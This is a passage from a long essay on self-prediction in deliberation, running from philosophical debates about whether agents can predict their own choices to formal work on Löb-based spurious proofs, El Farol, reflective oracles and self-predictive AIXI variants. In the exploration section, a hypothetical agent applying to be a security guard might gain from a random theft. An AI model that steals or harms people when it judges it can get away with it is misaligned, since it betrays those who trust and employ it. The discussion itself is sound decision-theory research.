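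Rabinowicz answers that someone can accept a combination without accepting each part on its own. For example, a motorist behind a slow vehicle is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi was not persuaded, and he replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a tribute for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday.

### Probabilities while deciding

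Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. He argues that people deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. While choosing his wine, for example, he can judge that he is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a shot of petrol.

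Hájek also argues that gaps in an agent's probabilities for his own choices would spread to other events. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. In reply to Levi, Hájek points out that you can be certain you will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and that you deliberate to find out.

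The philosopher Huw Price argued that, from her own point of view, someone who is deciding has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek, following James Joyce, replies that she has better evidence than anyone else, because her own will produces it. If she is choosing a wine, for example, she may notice a slight leaning towards the red before anyone else could detect it.

Vavova describes the disputed view as the claim that it isn't rational to take predictions of your choice into account while you deliberate. You could follow that advice and still have probabilities for your choices. According to Hájek, Price has moved towards a similar position, on which these probabilities exist but are "muted" and don't guide the decision. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) that the two sides often disagree only about words. On their account, the thesis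 holds if one defines probabilities by bets, as Frank Ramsey did, and fails if one extends his model in a trivial way. They seem right about whether the probabilities exist. But an agent can't always mute them, because in some decisions they are evidence about the world.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed such a decision in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are extremely reliable, has already predicted which city he will be in and will be waiting there. The man can therefore infer where Death is likely to be from his beliefs about where he will go.

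In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a step-by-step change in an agent's beliefs about what it will do. The agent starts with a probability for each act, works out which act looks better given those probabilities, raises the probability of that act, and repeats. Hájek cites this as an account in which these probabilities are central to deciding.

Let p be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. If he trusts Death's prediction completely, p is also his probability that Death will be there. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and subtract 0.1 for the trouble of the journey. Since he cannot change a prediction that Death has already made, he rates each city by the chance that Death is in the other one:

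value of Aleppo = (1 − p) − 0.1 = 0.9 − p

value of Damascus = p

If p is 0.8, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.8, so he leans towards staying in Damascus and p falls. If p is 0.2, Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.2, so p rises. The values are equal when 0.9 − p = p, so p = 0.45.

Whether he reaches this resting point depends on how strongly he reacts. If each round of reasoning moves p by a quarter of the difference between the two values, p goes from 0.8 to 0.625, 0.5375 and then 0.494, halving its distance from 0.45 each time. If each round moves p by the whole difference, p alternates between 0.8 and 0.1 forever. The pollster had the same problem when she corrected her forecasts by too much.

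When the man believes there is a 45% chance that he will go to Aleppo, he has no reason to revise that belief, but also no reason to prefer either city. If he becomes certain that he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better, and vice versa. He could make the 45% belief accurate by using a random device that sends him to Aleppo with that probability, but this won't save him if Death can foresee what the device will do.

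*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that full information about a free agent and her situation will not always be enough to predict her choice, even if she doesn't choose at random. The resting point shows how that could happen if the information covers only beliefs and desires, because the man's beliefs and desires favour neither city at that point. If the information also covers his brain, and the world is deterministic, an onlooker could in principle predict where he goes, as Death does.

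### The five-and-ten problem

Gibbard and Harper designed their case so that knowing one's choice makes that choice look bad, but in the five-and-ten problem such knowledge ought to be harmless. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent is a program that knows its own source code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

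The agent spends a limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to find no such proof, since the ten pays more. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

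1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the search. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In standard logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, so the second half of P is also true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from the two source codes.
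5. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So if the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Each step is valid, but the agent treats P as if it showed what *would* happen if it took the ten. The second half of P is true only because the agent never takes the ten. That also means the agent never sees the ten pay out, and thinking for longer doesn't help. In forecasting terms, "I will take the five" and "I will take the ten" are both self-consistent predictions.

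An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, the formula for the probability of a consequence given that act becomes 0/0. An agent that never gives an option probability 0 avoids this, so the weak thesis may be more useful as advice to designers than as a claim about human minds.

Some uncertainty about its own choice is often not enough, though. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then probably do other harmful things. The agent can correctly conclude that going right usually accompanies disaster. But if it goes left for that reason, it has made a mistake, because going right with undamaged circuits might be safe.

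### Does random exploration help?

One remedy is to force the agent to try each option occasionally. In epsilon-exploration, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε. If ε is 2% and a random choice is equally likely to be either bill, the agent takes the ten by chance about once in a hundred rounds. It needs only a few such rounds to learn that the ten pays ten dollars.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as exceptions and still believe that taking the ten yields nothing in ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure what it will do does something else. This makes the agent a counterpredictive device that falsifies its own confident forecasts, so the remedy works by limiting self-prediction.

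Exploration needs many similar decisions, and each random act carries a risk. A robot that explores by occasionally stepping off a cliff may be destroyed before it learns much. Even with unlimited safe attempts, exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-off. But an agent that learned from this to steal routinely would not be hired.

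Random exploration therefore corrects the mistake about the bills but can create a new one when others respond to what the agent is disposed to do. Demski and Garrabrant know of no complete solution. They point out that people easily take the ten, even when they know in advance that they will. Someone who tries to imagine taking the five may think "I'd have to be blind", but she still sees that the five is worse.

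### Decisions as predictions that come true

Some philosophers think that being self-fulfilling is part of what makes something a decision. Elizabeth Anscombe asked how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that someone deciding what to do can correctly predict any of several acts, because she will do whichever one she predicts. On his view, an intention is a belief about one's own conduct that makes itself true. Ismael makes a similar point about the moment of choice, when "I will decide to go" amounts to deciding to go. If this is right, deliberation is compatible with prediction, because deliberation ends in a prediction.

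Some AI researchers use the same idea to define actions and goals for a system that only makes predictions. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it, because the system's outputs affect the world. A goal is an event that is likely according to the system's self-model, but only if the system acts to bring it about. You may be equally confident that the sun will rise and that you will soon drink some water, but only drinking the water can be a goal because it depends on you.

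The account is meant to fit language models, which write by predicting the next piece of text. If other software runs the commands a model writes, predicting a command leads to its execution. The account does not fit every prediction such a model makes, since guessing how a stranger's sentence ends does not make it end that way. It also has difficulty with distant goals, because a young athlete may train for an Olympic medal while thinking she probably won't win one.

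A self-fulfilling belief is not always a decision. An insecure man who expects his lover to leave helps to make it happen, but he hasn't decided that she should go. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which you predict your own act without deciding on it. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain to control your thoughts and behaviour, and they tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict you will go. If you had decided to go, you would also have a view of your future, but you would base it on your reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely.

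The five-and-ten agent shows why reasons matter. If a decision only had to come true, deciding to take the five would be as good as deciding to take the ten. An account like Velleman's therefore needs a criterion besides accuracy for choosing among the predictions that would come true.

### Is the future open for an agent?

Ismael uses interference to explain why the future seems open to us and the past does not. Your decision strongly affects what you do, so you have to predict your decision to predict your act. Once you make the decision, any evidence about what you were going to decide becomes irrelevant. Until then, you can treat any prediction as a reason to do something else. In her example, you spend a whole night on a big decision and settle on the cautious option. Your partner remarks that this was predictable, which makes you so angry that you choose the other option.

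Ismael concludes that an agent cannot treat its own future as already there to be known, because that future can be no more settled than the agent's decisions. Interference alone does not distinguish past from future, so she uses thermodynamics to explain the difference. Because the universe began in a highly ordered state, events leave traces only after they happen. Someone who walks across a beach, for example, can expect to find footprints there afterwards. Acting on a prediction likewise affects only what comes later.

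Price, in *The practical arrow*, replies that a system can observe itself, and even disturb what it observes, without being an agent. He imagines angels, adapted from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who sit on the shoulders of Berliners and try to predict them. An angel's prediction may unsettle the person and so turn out wrong. But the angels have no wishes about the material world and make no decisions in it. A mind related to its own body in this way would have no sense of controlling the future. Price thinks Ismael takes agency for granted here and would probably agree.

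Price also objects that Ismael has not explained why we cannot affect the past. Suppose craving a certain doughnut is a sign of a Berlin childhood. A woman who has forgotten where she grew up cannot choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, because a choice made for that reason would no longer be a sign of her childhood. Price's explanation is that deliberation comes before the act, so it breaks the act's link with earlier events but not with later ones. Ismael's account needs this step, but it is not a large repair, since Price himself says that interference gives her the means to make it.

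In *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023) doubt that her account explains the feeling of openness. People have never been able to predict the future in detail, for ordinary practical reasons, so learning that such prediction is also impossible in principle adds little to an explanation of how the future feels. They also note that people can roughly predict their own choices, just as they can roughly reconstruct the past. Reconstructing the past is easier, but only by degree, whereas the future feels different in kind.

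Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's main example is Pippa, who works in Michigan and is deciding whether to take a job in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet watches her gather information and thinks Pippa is bound to stay. During a tea break, Pippa has the same thought about herself, for the same reasons. She then goes back to deliberating and decides to stay. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that one part of her mind deliberates while another predicts the result without affecting the deliberation. Rabinowicz mentions a similar division between a part of the mind that assigns probabilities and a part that chooses.

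The non-interference assumption therefore holds for Pippa's choice, even though she is predicting herself. It would fail if her prediction made her abandon her research, or if it annoyed her so much that she took the job in Hong Kong. Ismael's argument applies fully only to a mind in which every part affects every other, and how far human minds are like that is an empirical question. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller hope to test whether people who can watch their own deliberation without disturbing it experience time differently from people who can't.

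## Can the members of a group predict the group?

Pippa could predict her own choice because the predicting part of her mind didn't interfere with the deliberating part. In a group, people often act on their forecasts of what the group will do, so the forecasts help to determine the result. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur 1994) gives an example based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide whether to go. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home. They don't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

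No forecast that they all share can come true. If everybody expects 40 people, all 100 go, and if everybody expects 75, nobody goes. Attendance drops from 100 to 0 when the shared forecast reaches 60, so the graph of v jumps across the diagonal without meeting it. As with the drivers and their traffic forecasts, the non-interference assumption is nearly true for one person's forecast but false for everybody's together.

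### What happens when the forecasts differ

Arthur simulated the bar with several dozen simple forecasting rules. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, and another predicts the same attendance as five weeks ago. Another reflects last week's figure around 50, so that 35 becomes 65, and one always predicts 67. He gave each simulated person a random set of rules, for example 6, 12 or 23 of them. Every week each person acted on whichever of her rules had been most accurate so far, then updated the scores of all her rules.

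Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. These proportions persisted even though the rules in use kept changing. Arthur compares this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. Regular cycles did not last. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed home and broke the pattern.

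Arthur explains the balance by supposing that, for some time, 70% of the rules in use predict a crowd. Only about 30 people then go, which improves the record of rules that predict about 30. People switch to those rules and start going again. He admits that this argument seems hard to make mathematically exact. The balance also depends on people having varied rules, because if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. Arthur would be surprised if cleverer rules changed the results in any important way, but he did not test this.

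Someone who has seen these results can forecast the long-run average. That doesn't help her decide whether to go this Thursday, because she needs to know whether this week's attendance will be above or below 60.

### Models that contain each other

The people in Arthur's example look for patterns in past attendance figures and do not model one another. Someone who wanted to predict this Thursday's attendance from its causes would have to model the other 99 people. If they did the same, her model of each person would have to include that person's model of her, which would include her model of that person, and so on.

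*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Say that Maya wins a dollar if the choices match, and Dan wins it if they differ. Both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

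Even a better method than simulation would not let Maya and Dan both predict each other. If Maya is going to choose heads and Dan foresees it, he will choose tails. If she foresees that, she will choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she was going to choose heads. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it does not also take part in the game. Lewis and Richardson had found a similar conflict when Scriven's chooser and predictor each had to calculate for longer than the other.

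Game theory usually avoids the problem by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. Each can then know the other's probabilities without being able to exploit them. Arthur notes a similar equilibrium for El Farol, in which each person forecasts a crowd with probability 0.4 and a quiet evening with probability 0.6. An equilibrium identifies mutually consistent predictions, but it doesn't explain how the players would arrive at them.

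### The grain of truth

Players who repeat a game might learn to predict one another. Each starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, and updates it after every round. A strategy is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next move after any history of play. As before, the prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

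Even a small grain is enough for learning. Suppose Dan's strategy is deterministic and Maya gives it a prior probability of 1/1,000. Her prior then gives his whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long they play. Each round in which she gives his actual move a probability of 1/2 or less at least halves the probability of the sequence. Ten such rounds would reduce it to 1/1,024 or less, so there can be at most nine.

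Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this kind of learning leads to equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The players repeat the same game for ever, see all past moves, and know their own payoffs. Each does what is best given her beliefs, and assigns positive probability to every course of play that has a positive probability of occurring. Then, for any ε above zero, with probability 1 the players will from some point on play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than ε by changing her strategy. The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

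The condition on beliefs is hard to satisfy when every player is learning. Each player's strategy is then a best response to her own prior, so the other players' priors have to include such best responses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to priors over that class.

Some small classes have this property. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. One such class contains strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies does best by using one too, since nothing can restore cooperation once someone has defected. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth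 Problem*, point out that the class loses this property if it also includes "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The best response to a prior that includes tit for tat may lie outside the class.

The class of all computable strategies is large enough to be interesting, but it has the same problem. The best response to a prior over all of them is generally not computable, so it falls outside the class. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than its environment, which is impossible for both players when each is part of the other's environment.

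### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements cannot all hold together. His result applies to repeated games in which no move is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. A player who moves without seeing the opponent's choice must also be able to guarantee herself less than one who sees it first. Matching pennies qualifies, since Maya can guarantee herself nothing if she has to commit to heads or tails, but wins every time if she sees Dan's coin. According to Wyeth and colleagues, no class of strategies for such a game can satisfy all of these conditions:

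- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another strategy in the class.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that uses only moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows roughly how the conditions conflict. Suppose the class contains a deterministic strategy S that is a nearly best response for Maya. Swapping heads and tails in S gives Dan a strategy that does the opposite in every round, so it is in effect a counterpredictive device for S. Maya can learn to predict Dan's strategy because it is in the class, and she should then win nearly every round. But S loses every round against it, so S is not a nearly best response.

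Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose a win with tails is worth a dollar to Maya and a win with heads is worth 0.3 cents more, and Dan does not know this. Let q be her probability that Dan will choose heads. She is willing to randomise only if both choices are worth exactly the same to her:

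1.003q = 1 − q

This gives q ≈ 0.49925. To keep Maya indifferent, Dan would have to choose heads with exactly that probability, without knowing the payoff it depends on. If such small differences in payoff can take any value in a continuous range, an exact match has probability zero, so Maya and Dan will not randomise. If each could also predict the other, the loser of every round would foresee the loss and switch.

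Foster and Young conclude that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. They find that, even with experience, the predicted probability of a move differs substantially from the true one in a positive fraction of rounds. Their result covers players who learn only from each other's observed moves, so it leaves open whether players with another source of information could do better.

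### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues provide such a source, called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult that same oracle. A halting oracle, which can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, would not be enough, because it would let Maya predict an ordinary program but in general not an opponent who also consults a halting oracle.

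Each query consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and may send queries to the oracle. If M always stops and outputs either 0 or 1, the rules are:

P(M outputs 1) > p: the oracle answers "yes"

P(M outputs 1) < p: the oracle answers "no"

P(M outputs 1) = p: the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes"

To see why the last rule matters, suppose a program D queries the oracle about whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. (The recursion theorem allows D to refer to its own code.) D outputs 0 if the oracle returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". If the oracle returns "yes" with probability a, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

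1. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, so a would be 1. But then 1 − a would be 0.
2. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, so a would be 0. But then 1 − a would be 1.
3. So 1 − a = 1/2, which means that a = 1/2.

The oracle can answer consistently only by tossing a fair coin, which the rules allow because D then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If D asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time, and D would output 1 with probability 0.3.

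D closely resembles the switch that goes up only if the announced probability of "up" is below 1/2, for which no announcement was correct. The oracle succeeds because it gives D only a "yes" or "no" instead of announcing the probability, and that answer is random when the probability equals the threshold. A program can estimate D's probability to any precision by querying the oracle at thresholds such as 0.49, which gets a definite "yes", and 0.51, which gets a definite "no". But it cannot use the answers to establish that the probability is exactly 1/2.

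Some programs may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer "yes" for any p below 0.3 and "no" for any p above 0.5, but the rules don't constrain its answer in between. In effect, it can divide the remaining 20% between the two outputs in any proportion. Leike and colleagues prove that, because of this freedom, reflective oracles don't provide a general way to decide whether programs stop.

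### Why such an oracle exists

The rules might contradict each other for some complicated set of programs, so the existence of a reflective oracle needs a proof. Fallenstein and colleagues begin with two infinite lists of probabilities, which can initially take any values. One list gives the probability of "yes" for every query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1, counting each stage of a program's run as a separate program.

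A procedure then revises both lists. For each query, it compares p with the listed probability that M outputs 1. It sets the probability of "yes" to 1 if the listed probability is higher than p and to 0 if it is lower, and permits any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal. For each program, the new probability depends on the next step. If that step is a fair coin toss, the procedure averages the listed probabilities for the two stages that may follow. If it is a query, the procedure weights those two probabilities by the listed probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the procedure can leave both lists unchanged, the list for queries describes a reflective oracle.

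The proof therefore needs a fixed point, as the proof for a single election forecast did. Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because an answer can jump from "no" to "yes" when a program's probability passes p. Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's theorem for functions whose value at each point may be a set. Each set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and the function's graph must include its edges. At the jump, the set is the full range from 0 to 1. This fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line, so the graph can no longer cross the diagonal without touching it. Since there are infinitely many programs, the proof uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions.

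### How players use the oracle

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, heads is worth 0.7 to Maya and tails 0.4, given how Dan will play. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is "yes", so she chooses heads. She doesn't have to know the two values beforehand, because the program can obtain them by simulating the game with each of her possible moves. The simulation includes Dan's program, but that program only sends one query to the oracle and acts on the answer, so it finishes. Maya and Dan can therefore take each other into account without an endless simulation.

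If heads and tails are worth the same to a player, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle may choose for her at random. In matching pennies, the oracle is consistent only if it chooses for both players with a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium and, conversely, that for each equilibrium of a game some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

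### Supplying the grain of truth

These players know the game and have each other's source code. Leike and colleagues used the same oracles for players who have to learn. Their class of strategies contains every one that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable ones. If a program might never produce a move, the oracle supplies the missing probabilities, so every program defines a complete strategy.

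A program with the oracle can compute the predictions that follow from a prior over this class. It can also compute a best response to them, by comparing the values of the available moves as Maya did and letting the oracle break ties. The best response therefore belongs to the same class. Players no longer need more computing power than their opponents, because they all consult the same oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues' proof gives no way to find such an oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, one can guess that a program will never stop, and change the guess if it does. The guess is eventually right in every case, but while the program is running, nobody knows whether the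 guess will change.

The method numbers all queries in a list. At stage k, it picks provisional probabilities for the answers to the first k queries, then runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether the answers break the rules. If they do, it tries other answers, returning to earlier stages if necessary. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the method returns to it only finitely often. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

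A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know they are playing matching pennies. Maya keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Dan always chooses heads, so she wins two rounds in three. Either could do better, but under each player's prior, departing from the pattern very probably means never winning again. They therefore never try anything else and don't discover that their priors are wrong.

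Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to her current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes her try moves she would otherwise avoid. They prove that if everyone plays this way in any computable game, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

### What the 2025 paper added

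Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on players who use Thompson sampling in unknown games. They explicitly construct the class of strategies and a prior that gives every strategy in it some weight. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They also withdraw the earlier claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Their version of the oracle handles more than two possible moves, and players with different sets of moves.

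In matching pennies, Bayesian players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. That response may lie outside the class, but the class does contain a best response that breaks ties using the oracle's random answers.

The same feature explains why Nachbar's result does not apply. Suppose all programs are numbered, and a strategy uses the oracle in round t to do the opposite of what program t would probably do. This strategy differs in at least one round from every deterministic strategy in the class, because each of those is one of the numbered programs. The class therefore lacks the deterministic substitutes that Nachbar's conditions require.

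Foster and Young's impossibility result does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues allow only games that a program can describe, with or without the oracle, and there are far fewer of these games than there are values in a continuous range. Foster and Young's result still holds for players whose private payoffs vary continuously.

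*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a universal predictor on these oracles and defines "embedded equilibria" for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents.

### Time and a shared oracle

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think highly of agents built on reflective oracles, partly because an ordinary program can approximate them with answers that improve over time. This property, called limit-computability, sets no bound on how long a good approximation takes. Wyeth and Hutter also call the agents' unbounded computing power a serious limitation. Arthur's bar-goers each need only a few simple rules, but they achieve stable average attendance, not reliable weekly forecasts.

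The players must also share one oracle, because many different oracles satisfy the rules. At El Farol, if people take into account that they add to the crowd themselves, one equilibrium is for the same 59 people to go every week. Those 59 enjoy themselves, and anyone who joined them would be the sixtieth. There are more than 10^28 ways to choose the 59, and each choice corresponds to at least one reflective oracle.

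The people are numbered from 1 to 100. Oracle A predicts that numbers 1 to 59 will go, and oracle B predicts that numbers 42 to 100 will go. Either oracle is correct if everyone uses it. But if numbers 1 to 50 consult A and numbers 51 to 100 consult B, all 100 people go, each expecting an attendance of only 59.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They speculate that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture or for parts of a single mind. Shared habits could help people settle on the same equilibrium, such as a custom about who goes to the bar on which Thursday. But such a custom covers only familiar situations, whereas a reflective oracle has to answer queries about every program.

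## What happens when an ideal Bayesian agent predicts its own actions?

Players who share a reflective oracle can predict one another, but each may still treat its own policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, as outside the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent decoupled. Several theorists have tried to include the agent in its own predictions, starting from AIXI, the ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

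After each action, AIXI receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its prior covers every environment that a program can describe and favors simpler ones, giving an environment weight 2^−K if its shortest program has K bits. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' law after each percept, then plans ahead over all possible percepts and takes the first action of the best plan. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the actions, so the prior contains no hypothesis about AIXI's own policy. AIXI doesn't need one, because it works out its later actions as part of the plan.

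### Self-AIXI

AIXI has to repeat this planning after every percept. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces most of the planning with self-prediction. It has a second prior, over policies, and treats its own past actions as evidence about which policy it is running. After history h, Self-AIXI takes the action a with the highest Q(h, a), which is the reward it expects if it takes a and then acts as its self-model predicts.

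This rule optimises only one choice at a time, but the improvements accumulate. The agent estimates that each action it chooses is at least as good as the average of those its self-model predicted. The action then joins the history, the self-model learns to predict it, and the next choice improves on the better prediction. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, adding one step of planning to a self-model that already reflects one step has the effect of two steps, and so on. Game-playing programs such as MuZero similarly train a network to predict the results of their own search. In small experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

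Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under certain conditions. One condition is that Self-AIXI's class of policies contains the policy it actually follows, which is a grain of truth about itself. They suggest adding the policy to the class if it is missing, but this may change the policy the agent follows, so the grain of truth problem arises again. Reflective oracles solve the problem here too.

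Another condition is that the self-model predicts good behaviour nearly as well after unusual actions as after usual ones. Suppose an agent plays the same short game many times. Going left gives a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where "up" gives a reward of 5 and "down" gives nothing. The agent knows all this and would certainly choose "up" if it got there, but its self-model gives "up" a probability of only 10%. Going right therefore looks worth 0.5, so the agent goes left every time and never sees itself choose "up". If the self-model had started at 50%, going right would have looked worth 2.5, and the agent would have gone right, seen itself choose "up", and soon corrected the error.

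Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture for priors that weight hypotheses by program length. They show that, for any fixed number of planning steps, one can choose the programming language and a computable environment so that the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. Planning two steps ahead would solve the game above, but for any fixed number of steps there is a longer game in which the agent can still fail. If the number of planning steps grows without limit, the agent no longer needs the condition.

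### What the separate priors assume

Self-AIXI's two priors are independent. For a policy π and an environment ν, the joint prior is

w(π, ν) = w(π) × w(ν)

After any history, the weight of the pair is proportional to

[w(π) × P(actions | π)] × [w(ν) × P(percepts | ν)]

where each probability also takes into account what came before in the history. The policy appears only in the left bracket and the environment only in the right, so the two remain independent however long the agent learns. It follows that

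P(next percept | history, action, π) = P(next percept | history, action)

for every policy π. Once the agent has settled on an action, learning more about its own policy would not change its forecast of how the environment will respond.

This belief is the non-interference assumption, Y(m) = Y(m′), where Y is the environment's response to a given action and the agent's policy, which the model process carries out, replaces m.

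The belief in independence is stronger than the non-interference assumption in one respect, because it excludes correlation as well as influence. Suppose an exact copy of the agent is running in another room. Changing the first agent's calculations would not affect the copy, so there is no interference. But anyone who learns what the first agent does also learns what the copy does in the same situation, and a prior that treats the two as independent cannot represent this.

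The belief is also compatible with some interference. An ideal Bayesian's prior and history together determine its forecasts, so an environment that reacts to the forecasts formally reacts to histories in a complicated way. Self-AIXI could learn to predict such an environment if its class included it. But no ordinary program can exactly compute the forecasts of a predictor with a universal prior, so a class of computable environments will generally not include an environment that reacts to them.

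### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to remove the independence. Their agent, joint AIXI, has a single universal prior over whole histories, in which actions and percepts alternate. Each hypothesis is a program that generates both. The forecast for a percept e, if the agent takes action a after history h, is

P(e | h, a) = P(h, a, e) / P(h, a)

When an ideal Bayesian agent predicts its own actions, each action changes the weights of its hypotheses, because programs that assigned the action a high probability gain weight over those that did not. The agent can therefore treat its own action as evidence about the world.

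Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment, in which the reward is always equal to the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. AIXI does learn this environment, because the grain of truth in its prior keeps the probability of the whole run of correct percepts above a fixed minimum. For joint AIXI, the probability of the correct percepts shrinks towards zero on some infinite sequences of actions. The proof uses a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected symbols in a sequence.

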